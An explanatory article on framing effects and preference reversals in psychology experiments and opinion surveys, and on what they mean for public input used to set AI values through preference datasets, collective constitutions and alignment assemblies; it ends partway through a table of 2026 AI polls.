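# Preference reversals under equivalent wordings, and what they mean for public input to AI values

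## Stated values, equivalent wordings and the ways the public is asked about AI

A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by describing the same options in different words. In a preference reversal, a change in wording or in the way of asking switches which of two options a person or a majority favours. Psychologists have studied such effects since the late 1960s, largely with gambles and medical choices, and survey researchers have found them in opinion polls. They matter for artificial intelligence because developers and civic groups now ask members of the public how AI systems should behave, and use the answers to write rules for those systems or to train them.

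Suppose a company needs a rule on whether its chatbot may tell users what dose of a medicine to take when no doctor has approved the advice. It polls 2,000 people, split at random into two halves. The first half is asked "Should the company allow the chatbot to give such advice?", and 42% say yes and 58% say no. The second half is asked "Should the company forbid the chatbot to give such advice?", and 44% say yes and 56% say no. A rule-writer who saw only the first set of answers would conclude that most people oppose the advice, and would prohibit it. If the same rule-writer saw only the second set, they would conclude that most people oppose a ban, and would permit the advice. The margin of error with 1,000 people in each half is about three percentage points, so chance does not explain the gap between the 42% who would allow the advice and the 56% who would not forbid it.

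### Same options, same method, same menu

Two sentences are logically equivalent when they are true in exactly the same situations. The company's two questions are equivalent in the sense that answering yes to one commits a person to the same rule as answering no to the other, provided that the company allows whatever it does not forbid. Without that assumption, a respondent who thinks the company should have no policy on the matter could say no to both questions without contradiction.

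Two sentences can be strictly equivalent and still suggest different things. "Forbid" brings to mind a ban and someone to enforce it, while "allow" can sound like approval. A colleague who says a chatbot gets 90% of dosage questions right seems to be recommending it, while one who says it gets 10% wrong seems to be warning about it, even though the accuracy is the same. Listeners who infer something from the speaker's choice of words are not making a logical mistake.

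Description invariance is the requirement that preferences stay the same when the same options are described differently. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, treat it as essential to any theory of how people ought to choose. They hold that two descriptions should lead to the same choice if the person choosing would, on reflection, regard them as describing one problem. They cite a study in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read how many patients out of 100 would be alive after treatment, after one year and after five years; others read how many would be dead at the same points. In the first group 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% in the second. Most people in both groups still chose surgery, so this large framing effect did not reverse the majority's preference. The majority's preference did reverse in the same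 researchers' better-known problem about a disease outbreak.

Procedure invariance is the requirement that preferences stay the same across ways of asking, such as choosing, pricing, rating or ranking. The psychologist Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, compares this to finding the heavier of two objects, which gives the same answer whether they are put on opposite sides of a pan balance or weighed separately on a sliding scale. Preferences often fail this requirement. In one experiment that Slovic reviews, people chose between cleaner air and a better computer, and also stated how much money each improvement was worth to them. About 41% chose the cleaner air but put the higher price on the computer. The options and their descriptions stayed the same, so this reversal violates procedure invariance but not description invariance. The dosage poll violates description invariance instead,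 because both halves answered yes or no and only the description differed.

Changing the set of options is different from the other two changes, though reports of polls often confuse them. Suppose the company adds a third option, that the chatbot may give the advice if it also tells the user to check with a pharmacist. Many people who had opposed the advice might now accept it. This would break neither invariance requirement, because they face a new choice. Adding "I don't know" also changes the set, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite survey research in *Position*, a paper on human feedback in AI training, in which this addition alone shifted the results dramatically. Under a separate rule, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a new option should not alter how a person ranks the two old ones against each other. But a fall in one option's share after a third is added does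 not show that anyone has broken even that rule. Before two polls on AI can count as evidence of a reversal, someone has to check that respondents had the same options in both.

### What may lie behind an answer

Some people who answer the dosage question made up their minds long ago, but they can still report their preference wrongly now and then because they misread the scale or have to fit a clear view to a vague question. Such errors are random if they run equally in both directions, and random errors cancel out over many questions. In *The Strength of Issues*, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) averaged many American survey questions on one broad area, such as government involvement in the economy. They found that people's positions were well structured and stable, and that stability rose steadily with the number of questions.

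A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the matter. The idea goes back to *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, in which the political scientist Converse examined interviews where the same Americans answered the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side twice, while coin tosses would have produced 10. Converse proposed that some people have a fixed opinion and the rest answer at random. The result would be 13 in 20 if 6 had a fixed opinion and 14 guessed, since half of the guessers would take the same side again by chance. This model almost perfectly fitted one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power. It fitted the others less well, which Converse attributed to a small group who had really changed their minds.

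A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. Slovic contrasts this with reading a preference off a master list. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue that most people have reasons for both sides of a political issue, recall a sample of them when an interviewer asks, and answer from that sample. They borrow the case of Vincent Sartori, whom another researcher had interviewed at length about guaranteed incomes. Sartori thought most of the rich undeserving and was also angry at "welfare cheats", and he could not decide how much weight to give each thought. He had opinions but no single position that a better questionnaire could have recovered.

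Repeating a question does not separate these cases well, because answers change in all of them. Zaller and Feldman report that only 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer when asked either of two questions again six months later. About 30% would have done so by chance, and all three accounts are consistent with such figures. A population can also include more than one kind of respondent. In *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, Kiley (2021) sorted respondents' answers to 544 questions from ten surveys that were repeated with the same people. On some questions, 70% or more gave stable answers, and on others more than 70% seemed to form a new answer each time. Overall, vacillation was more common than stability.

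Rewording a question is more informative than repeating it. Random error has no direction, so it cannot turn a majority into a minority. If 70% of people favour a rule and one in ten ticks the wrong box, the poll will show 66% under either wording. Guessing likewise pulls a result towards 50% but not past it. A reversal between two large random groups, as in the dosage poll, therefore needs something that pushes answers in a particular direction under each wording. The two wordings might do this by bringing different considerations to mind.

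Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, could also produce a reversal. If 40 out of 100 people want the chatbot to give dosage advice, 40 do not, and 20 agree with anything, then 60 will agree with "The chatbot may give dosage advice" and 60 will agree with "The chatbot must not give dosage advice". An organiser who tested only one of these statements would report 60% support for it. But acquiescence would not explain the invented poll, where the majority said no both times.

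### From answers to model behaviour

The most direct channel from the public to an AI model is a preference dataset, a collection of human ratings or comparisons of AI outputs that developers use to train or evaluate models. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use these marks to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers, with higher scores for those people would probably prefer. They then adjust the chatbot over many practice answers so that its answers score higher. The wording of the prompt and of the instructions to raters can affect which answers people mark as better. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which different raters may take to mean informative, emotionally supportive or practical enough to act on.

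A common formula for the reward model, the Bradley-Terry model, shows how a reversal passes into training. If r(A) and r(B) are the numbers for two answers, the formula gives the probability that a rater prefers A as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If r(A) and r(B) are equal, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is one half. If 60% of raters prefer A, the best fit for that pair puts r(A) about 0.41 above r(B). If different instructions lower that share to 40%, the best fit puts r(A) about 0.41 below r(B), and training pushes the chatbot away from answers like A instead of towards them. The two numbers don't record which instructions the raters had.

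Ratings can also reach a model through a written document. In its collective alignment study, OpenAI had participants rank four candidate responses to each prompt, explain their choices and score short written criteria. Its researchers used this material to propose changes to the Model Spec, OpenAI's statement of how its models should behave. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it uses the document as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. In later work on the same prompts, OpenAI asked people who had just ranked responses to rate six criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). In this setup, the wording of each criterion matters as well as the wording of the prompt, and so does the method of asking. A participant might rank first a response with a feature that they then rate below zero. That need not be a preference reversal, since a response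 has many features, but someone who relied on the rankings to write a rule could write a different one from someone who relied on the ratings.

A collective constitution is a list of principles that organisers draw from public input and developers use to train an AI model. Typically, participants propose short statements about how the AI should behave and vote to agree, disagree or pass on one another's. Organisers remove unusable statements, select those with enough support, merge the ones that overlap and rephrase the results as principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes such a process, which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran in 2023 with about 1,000 American adults. The training method, Constitutional AI, extends reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model drafts an answer, criticises it using a principle and rewrites it.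 In a further stage, a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and developers train the reward model on those picks instead of human ones. Participants choose the wording when they write a statement, and organisers choose it again when they edit or merge statements. A model then judges answers by the final text, a step the voters never see. Acquiescence can also do the most harm when people vote to agree or disagree with single statements.

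An alignment assembly is a process in which members of the public discuss or vote on how AI should behave or how institutions should govern it. Its results usually take more steps to reach a model. Organisers set a core question, recruit participants, and pass on a ranking or a set of proposals, which a developer or a government may then act on. The core question limits what participants can contribute. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* describes a pilot with OpenAI that asked which risks and harms from language models the US public wanted to measure and mitigate. It produced a ranked list of risks, which the organisers intended for model evaluations, release criteria and regulation. The Anthropic pilot instead asked which principles the public wanted AI to follow, and so produced material for a constitution. Wording matters again when an assembly settles its conclusions.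 The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the report of an assembly of 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland, devotes a section to the final wording of their 20 proposals. Some assemblies concern laws rather than the behaviour of a particular model. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* covers one from October 2025, in which 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals in a Colorado act on automated decision-making that legislators had already drafted.

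## Laboratory experiments in which choices reverse

In a laboratory, an experimenter can keep the options fixed and change only the words or the way of asking, which the organisers of a public process can rarely do. Many of the classic experiments use gambles with stated odds and payoffs, so it is clear that people faced the same bet when they chose it and when they priced it.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

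Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, looked for pairs of bets on which people would contradict themselves. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Each was worth about $3.95 on average. Lichtenstein and Slovic had found earlier that people choose between bets mainly by the odds but price them mainly by the amounts. They therefore expected many people to choose the safer bet and then ask a higher price for the long shot.

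In their first experiment, 173 male students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair, without actually gambling. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They had chosen the safer bet about half the time, but 127 students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had done so. Only 29 ever priced the safer bet higher after choosing the long shot. The students had also rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, and these ratings were as strong when they reversed as when they did not, so indifference cannot explain the result.

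Two further experiments changed the task. The table shows how often students reversed in each direction, as a share of all their answers to pairs.

| Experiment | Students | Price they named | Stakes | Chose safer bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | Selling | Imaginary | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 66 | Buying | Imaginary | 27.1% | 12.7% |
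| 3 | 14 | Selling | Real money | 32.1% | 4.8% |

Buyers name lower prices than sellers, and in the second experiment prices for the long shots fell the most, which made the expected reversal less likely. The third experiment checked whether carelessness caused the reversals. Each student made every choice and named every price three times. Before the last round, the experimenter reminded him of his earlier answers and invited him to change them. A roulette wheel then settled the bets for winnings of up to $8, under rules that made it best for him to name the price he thought a bet was worth. Six of the 14 students still priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safer bet, and five more did so some of the time.

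Slips of the pen would also produce some reversals, so Lichtenstein and Slovic worked out what slips alone could do. Suppose that a student truly prefers the safer bet with probability p, in both tasks, and reports the opposite of his true preference with probability r when choosing and s when pricing. The two kinds of reversal then have these probabilities:

chose safer bet, priced long shot higher = p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s)

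chose long shot, priced safer bet higher = pr(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − r)s

To fit the results of the three experiments, p(1 − p) would have to equal 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270 respectively. Its maximum is 0.25, which it reaches when p is one half, so no error rates reproduce the data. Setting p to one half brings the model as close as possible to the required values, but the two formulas then become identical, so the two kinds of reversal should be equally common. In the first experiment, one was about 14 times as common as the other.

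The psychologists proposed that a person setting a price starts from the prize, which is already in dollars, and then lowers it to allow for the odds and the possible loss. A $4 prize with a 99% chance of winning needs little lowering, but a $16 prize with a 33% chance needs a great deal, and people do not lower it enough. In the first experiment, prices for the long shots averaged $3.56 more than the bets were worth. Results from the 49 pairs of bets in the second experiment support this explanation. When the long shot's prize was larger relative to the safer bet's, students were more likely to price the long shot above the safer bet, but their choices did not change. The size of the possible losses affected their choices but not their prices.

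Afterwards the experimenters interviewed 11 of the students who had played for real money and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic kept a transcript of one interview. The student had three times chosen a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600. Yet he had priced the safer bet at 400 points each time, and the long shot at 500, then 650, then 550. For students who would not change their answers, the experimenter had an argument known as a money pump. With this student's final prices, it would work like this. He buys the long shot for 550 points, the price he gave it. He swaps it for the safer bet, which he prefers, and then sells that for 400 points, also his own price. He is now 150 points poorer and has neither bet, and the experimenter can start again. Six of the 11 changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three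 more did after hearing about the money pump. The other two insisted that their original answers showed how they felt.

Standard economic theory doesn't allow for the effect, so economists had reason to hope it would go away. In 1979, Grether and Plott tried to eliminate it by using real money and taking other precautions, but they failed. The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic also took their bets to the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where experienced gamblers playing for real money made the same reversals.

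One of the students thought he had priced the long shot differently because, seen alone, it "wasn't being compared with something". Political judgments can also change when options are seen alone. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, describe an experiment about two candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and one who would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who judged the candidates separately thought better of the one with the clean record. People who saw them side by side preferred the one who would bring more jobs, presumably because it is hard to judge how good 5,000 jobs is without another number to compare it with. Similarly, some processes that collect opinions on AI have people compare two answers, while others have them score answers one at a time.

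### Lives saved and lives lost

In the disease problem, the description of the options changes but the way of asking stays the same. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that Programme A would save 200 people, while Programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose A. Another 155 students read that under Programme C 400 people would die, while Programme D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78% chose D. Programmes A and C have the same outcome, and so do B and D. Most students chose the certain result when they read about lives saved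 and the gamble when they read about deaths. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people judge risky options. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and each further life (or dollar) counts for less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that value grows with the square root of the number of lives. Saving 200 people is then worth 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth a third of 24.5, or 8.2, so people prefer the sure programme. When the starting point is that nobody has died, 400 deaths count as −20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths counts as −16.3, so they prefer the gamble. In the full theory, people also give probabilities too much or too little weight, which in this problem pushes in the same direction.

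In another of their problems, they asked 150 students to make two decisions at once. In the first, 84% chose a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000. In the second, 87% chose a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Together, the two majority choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The other two options together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether they win or lose, but only 3% of the students chose both. When the researchers offered the two combined gambles to 86 other students, all of them chose the better one.

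The disease problem has replicated well, though with a smaller effect than in the original study. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, gave it to 6,271 people in 36 samples, 11 of them outside the United States. They named the respondents' own country in the text and left out the word "Asian", which had described the disease in the original. The effect, measured as Cohen's d (the difference between two groups in standard deviations), was 0.60, compared with 1.13 in the original. If about half of all respondents chose the sure programme, that is a gap of about 29 percentage points between the two wordings, compared with 50 in the original. This can still reverse a majority, for instance from 64% to 35%. The effect was statistically significant in 86% of the samples, varied between samples no more than expected by chance, and was about the same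 online as in the laboratory. Some critics argue that the two wordings differ in meaning, for example because "200" can be read as "at least 200", but Joe and Leif (2013), in *Exactly*, report that the effect survives more precise wording.

At least one attempt to reproduce the effect has clearly failed. *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) reports a COVID version, put to 1,000 Americans in the autumn of 2020, in which they chose between two ways of loosening their state's restrictions. The share choosing the sure option differed by only about five points between the two wordings, which could easily be chance. Perhaps months of real argument about disease policy had made people think harder, although respondents who knew someone who had died of COVID showed a larger gap than everyone else, about 20 points. There were too few of them for a firm conclusion.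 Another possible reason is that the text was changed slightly to say that the sure option would save 200 "of those 600 people", which makes it easier to notice the other 400. Gaines also compares his result with 11 others from the same year. Most of them show a clear effect, though none as large as the original, so his survey looks like an exception.

### A first number that sets the rest

In the experiments above, people seem to react to something in the question, such as a prize or a death. Ariely and colleagues showed that an irrelevant number can also affect answers. In a business school class, 55 students looked at six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. For each product, they said whether they would buy it for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Then they stated the most they would pay. A random device decided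 whether one of their answers would count, and which one, so the purchases could be real.

Students whose digits were in the top fifth would pay $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth would pay $16. Yet nearly all the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. They knew which product they liked more but had little idea how much either was worth to them. Comparing prices across students would therefore be misleading, because the top fifth would pay $26 for the trackball, more than the bottom fifth would pay for the keyboard.

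The researchers call this pattern coherent arbitrariness. They suppose that a person starts with a range of acceptable prices instead of a single one, say $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine and $10 to $50 for a rare one. Asked whether they would pay $25 for the ordinary wine, the person could say yes or no. Once they have said yes, they have to value the rare wine at more than $25, and their later answers stay consistent with the first. An observer who saw only the later answers would find them orderly and might conclude that they reflected a settled preference.

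The students may not have known what the products were worth and taken the number as a hint. So in another experiment the researchers used something with no market price, an unpleasant high-pitched noise, and played it to 132 people before asking them anything. They then asked some people whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, asked others the same question about 50 cents, and asked the rest no such question. Everyone then named the payment they would need to hear the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds, nine times in all. People who were first asked about 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average, compared with about 40 for those first asked about 10 cents, even though everyone had heard the noise and saw the same list of prices that the computer might offer.

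Later experiments have been less consistent. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, pooled 53 studies of how an initial number affects the prices people name, and found a moderate effect, weaker than the early work had suggested. Maniadis, Tufano and List had earlier reported that they failed to repeat the result of Ariely and colleagues. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied that the new data were entirely consistent with the original. The gap between $16 and $56 comes from one class of 55 students and is probably larger than most people would show. For anyone who collects scores for proposed AI rules, the contrast between levels and rankings is more useful than the size of that gap. If the first rule on the list sets the level of a participant's scores, their ranking of the rules may still be meaningful even if the scores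 themselves are not.

### Moral judgments

Rules for AI systems often involve moral questions, and wording affects people's answers to these too, even though they might hold moral views more firmly than views on keyboards. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) collected published experiments in which researchers described the same moral choice by its good outcomes or its bad ones, such as lives saved or lives lost. They did so because some philosophers argue from framing effects that moral intuitions are unreliable. They found 109 articles reporting 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. In experiments that gave each wording to a different group, the pooled effect was d = 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57).

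The results behind that average vary widely, and sampling error could not explain about 80% of the variation between studies. On the researchers' estimate of the spread, the true effect in a comparable new study could lie almost anywhere between slightly below zero and 1.1. The evidence is also narrower than the phrase "moral judgments" suggests. Of 243 separate effects, 207 came from the disease problem itself or from a version with other numbers or another catastrophe. Only 25 came from scenarios in which no lives were at stake. Their average, 0.43, was close to the 0.51 for life-and-death scenarios, but 25 results are limited evidence for questions about a chatbot's honesty or fairness.

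Journals also tend to publish studies that find an effect. Without this bias, small studies should scatter evenly around the true effect, but McDonald and colleagues found few small studies with weak effects and a cluster of results at the usual threshold for statistical significance. When they added 93 hypothetical results to restore the balance, the pooled effect fell to 0.22. This correction may go too far, at least for the disease problem. Klein and colleagues reported every sample they collected and still found an effect of 0.60, slightly above the average of 0.55 in published studies of the original problem. There is no such check for other moral scenarios, where the true effect could well be nearer to 0.22.

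These averages don't show how many people would change their answer. In the original disease problem, 72% of one group chose the sure programme, compared with 22% of the other. That difference would appear if 50 people in every 100 switched to the gamble under the second wording and nobody switched the other way, or if 72 switched to the gamble and 22 switched away from it. In an earlier meta-analysis, Demaree-Cotton subtracted one group's percentage from the other's and concluded that about 80% of moral intuitions do not change with the wording. McDonald and colleagues reject that inference. To learn who switches, researchers have to give the same people both wordings. Only 19 of the 109 articles did this. Their pooled effect was 0.67, but it was calculated with a different formula, so it does not mean that framing has a stronger effect when one person sees both wordings. People who see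 both may also notice that they are equivalent and make their answers match.

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked 160 people in a park in Sweden to rate 12 moral statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). Half the participants rated general principles, and the others rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the state should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. The experimenter then asked them to turn back to the first page, read out three of their answers and explain them. By then, a lightly glued slip of paper had come off that page and stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing new versions of two of the three statements with the opposite meaning. "Forbidden", for example, had become "permitted". The participants' marks had not moved, so they now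 expressed the opposite view on those two statements.

Participants noticed something wrong on the spot in 41% of the altered answers, usually deciding that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. The share corrected rises to 47% when it includes answers that participants said afterwards had felt wrong. It was 50% for the news issues and 44% for the general principles. Altogether, 69% of participants accepted at least one of the two reversals. Three raters, who did not know the original answers, read transcripts of the explanations. Counting only the explanations on which all three agreed, 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their own position at least once.

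Some of these opinions were strong. Undetected reversals moved answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, and almost a third of the altered answers at the very ends of the scale went unnoticed. People who said they had strong moral convictions were no better than others at spotting the change. Politically active people did notice more of the changes immediately when the statements were about current issues than when they were about general principles.

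The original and altered statements contradict each other, so this is not a framing effect. The experiment also does not show how participants would have answered if they had read the altered statement first. Some may have trusted the mark on the paper over their own memory. The experiment does show that someone can fluently and sincerely defend a position they rejected a few minutes earlier. OpenAI asked participants in its collective alignment study to explain their rankings. Such explanations may be useful for drafting rules, but they are weak evidence that a person held the view before being asked to justify it.

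## Survey experiments on question wording

Survey researchers test wordings on the wider public with a split ballot, the design used in the invented poll about dosage advice. They divide a sample at random, give each half a different version of one question, and keep the rest of the questionnaire the same. Interviewers once assigned the versions by alternating them or flipping a coin, as Frankovic explains in *Forbid Or Allow?*, but computers now do it. Since the assignment is random, the two halves should hold the same opinions on average, and a difference well beyond the margin of error has to come from the wording.

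### Forbidding and not allowing

Donald Rugg published the best-known split ballot in 1941. Of the respondents asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, 75% said no. Of those asked whether it should forbid them, only 54% said yes. Frankovic, who directed surveys at CBS News, lists similar results from 1989. In New Zealand, 13% agreed that the law should allow public speeches promoting racism, but 31% disagreed that it should forbid them. In the United States, 19% would forbid marriages between black and white people, but 32% would not allow them. In another American experiment that year, however, 34% would forbid a speech by an admitted communist and 35% would not allow it.

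None of these wordings changed which side had the majority. Rugg's 21-point gap could do so only if opinion were more evenly divided. If the gap were the same on every issue, the two wordings would produce opposite majorities whenever between 50% and 71% of people said that something should not be allowed. In the invented poll, the figure is 58%, which is in that range, and the gap is 14 points.

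The linguist Bregje Holleman pooled the research since 1940 in *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (2010). People answer "no" when asked whether something should be forbidden more often than they answer "yes" when asked whether it should be allowed. The average effect is large, but it varies enormously between questions, and some experiments have found the opposite.

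A common explanation is that both "yes" answers sound extreme to people with weak views. Schuman and Presser, whose 1981 book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* collects many split ballots, attribute this to the connotations of the two verbs. Someone who doesn't much mind speeches against democracy may therefore say no to both questions. In Rugg's experiment, 25% would allow the speeches and 54% would forbid them, so on this account the gap is the remaining 21%, who would do neither. Hippler and Schwarz report four experiments with 1,008 German adults in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, which support the idea that indifferent respondents cause the gap.

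Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, asked whether wording affects the attitude people call to mind or only how they fit it to the available answers. Her later article *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (2006) favours the second possibility. In the ten experiments it describes, how extreme the answers sounded explained only part of the gap. People also understood the answers to "allow" questions less uniformly than the answers to "forbid" questions. If she is right, the 75% and 54% figures together show how many people are firmly on each side, but neither is the true level of opposition to the speeches.

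Yes-or-no questions force people with mild views to pick a side, so a finer scale might shrink the effect. *Positive vs. Negative* (Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues, 2016) tested this on a Dutch website that compares users' views with those of political parties. Before the 2014 city election in Utrecht, the researchers varied the wording of 16 statements for 31,112 users, who answered on a five-point scale from "completely agree" to "completely disagree". Some users read that the most polluting cars should be allowed in the city centre, and others read that they should be banned from it. Opposite words like these moved the average answer by 0.05 points, equivalent to one user in 20 shifting by one point. Adding a word such as "not" moved it by 0.02 points. Both shifts were in the direction that Rugg found.

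The effect of opposite words was more than six times as large among users with the least education and political interest as among those with the most. Holleman and colleagues also say the effect would lie between −0.59 and +0.69 points for 80% of statements, but this range is misleading because they calculated it from the differences between the statements' average scores, which reflect each statement's popularity rather than how much the effect of wording varied.

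The choice of verb may also affect how people respond to arguments. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* describes three experiments, with 655 participants in all, on topics such as euthanasia and genetically modified organisms. All participants read arguments for and against. Those who had to consider forbidding something then moved further from their initial view than those who had to consider allowing it. Swiss voters have decided by referendum whether to ban minarets, but the question could have been whether to allow them.

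### Agreeing with a statement and its opposite

People tend to say no both when asked whether to "forbid" something and when asked whether to "allow" it. Acquiescence should make them say yes to both, and with other statements it sometimes does. In an experiment by Schuman and Presser, about 60% of one group agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and about 57% of another group agreed that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. The two statements can't both be true, and someone who blames both equally should reject both.

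It is hard to predict which tendency will be stronger. Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013), in *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions*, review earlier studies with pairs such as "Advertising results in better products for the public" and the same sentence with "poorer" in place of "better". People usually agreed with the positive statement more often than they disagreed with the negative one. But in the researchers' own 12 experiments, where readers judged the quality of texts, the bias was in the opposite direction. For example, readers rated a text 0.59 points more personal, on a scale of about seven points, when asked how impersonal it was than when asked how personal it was. The wording had a consistent effect across the experiments for only five of the 13 adjective pairs.

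In Britain, YouGov tried to measure acquiescence by changing the form of a question about the war in Ukraine. When respondents could agree or disagree that the government was not doing enough to help, 24% agreed. When they could choose between "too little", "too much" and "about the right amount", 17% chose "too little". YouGov attributes the difference to acquiescence, but the second version added an answer option as well as changing the format.

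Agree/disagree statements can also distort comparisons between people. If enough respondents agree with every statement (acquiescence), two unrelated views will look related. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* covers 160 tests involving measures of traits such as populism and racism. Acquiescence could severely distort the apparent strength of a relationship, and it sometimes reversed the direction. Some organisers use the same format when they ask people to vote on proposed AI principles.

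### Opinions on unfamiliar subjects

Around 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked Cincinnati residents whether the government should repeal the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", which the researchers had made up. About a third took a side, and far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion. Schuman and Presser asked about real but obscure bills and concluded that many people guess what a law does from its name, then answer according to their general views. Such answers depend heavily on the name, though they are not random. Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) of Schuman and Presser's work recommends that surveys seeking informed opinion offer "don't know" as an answer.

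Whether a poll on AI offers "not sure" as an answer can greatly affect how many people give it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 33% of Americans were not sure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI. Only 1% were not sure whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate it. People were unlikely to be so much surer about the second question, so probably only the first offered "not sure" as an answer.

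The center also interviewed 1,241 of its respondents twice, about four months apart, so its results can be compared with Converse's finding that many answers change almost as if by chance. The correlation between the first and second answers was 0.64 for the expected impact of AI on the country and 0.55 for new data centers in the respondent's area. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the first answer predicts the second perfectly, and 0 that it does not predict it at all.) Correlations of this size fit both Converse's account and Zaller and Feldman's.

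Answers to a factual question, how often people used AI, had a correlation of only 0.66 between the two surveys. The opinions were therefore about as stable as people's reports of their own behaviour, though that behaviour may also have changed. Opinion on data centers did change, with opposition rising from 49% to 61%.

### Wordings that add a reason

Many experiments on question wording change the content of a question, so they do not test equivalent wordings. YouGov, for example, divided a British sample into three groups to ask about the European Convention on Human Rights. In the first group, 38% agreed and 41% disagreed that the country should leave to control its borders better. In the second, 61% agreed and 21% disagreed that it should remain to protect everyone's rights. The third group was asked a neutral question, and 20% were for leaving and 48% for staying.

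The reasons seem to have swayed many people who had no settled view. On the neutral question, 32% took neither side, compared with about 20% on each of the others. But leaving did not lead on any of the questions.

A single word can also give respondents a reason to choose an answer. Schuman and Presser found that more Americans would allow a speech against religion when the question included the word "freedom". The University of Mannheim's *New publication* notice describes a repeat of the experiment with 23,370 people in 11 countries. The effect appeared again in the United States and four other countries, so a word that changes answers in one country may not change them in another. The researchers attribute the differences between countries to cultural values.

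Such effects can also fade as people make up their minds. Frankovic recalls asking Americans whether the Iraq war had been worth its costs. Half the sample heard about "the result of the war" and half about "removing Saddam Hussein from power". Early in the war, more people thought it worthwhile when the question mentioned Saddam Hussein. Later the difference was small or absent.

Amsalem and Zoizner (2022), in *Real, but Limited*, pooled 138 experiments on framing in politics. They found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. The effects were smaller when people encountered competing frames. A frame may therefore change people's survey answers while having little influence on their behaviour.

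### Polls about AI

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys that recruited Americans at random instead of letting anyone sign up. All five found more negative than positive views of AI. The table shows three of them and earlier results from two of the same pollsters.

| Poll, 2026 | Question | Positive | Negative | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
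| Pew, February | Impact on society over 20 years | 16% | 40% | 44% |
| Annenberg, February–March | Impact on the US over 10 years | 17% | 42% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac, March | More good or more harm | 34% | 55% | 11% |
| Pew, June | More excited or more concerned | 9% | 52% | 39% |
| Annenberg, June–July | Impact on the US over 10 years | 18% | 39% | 43% |

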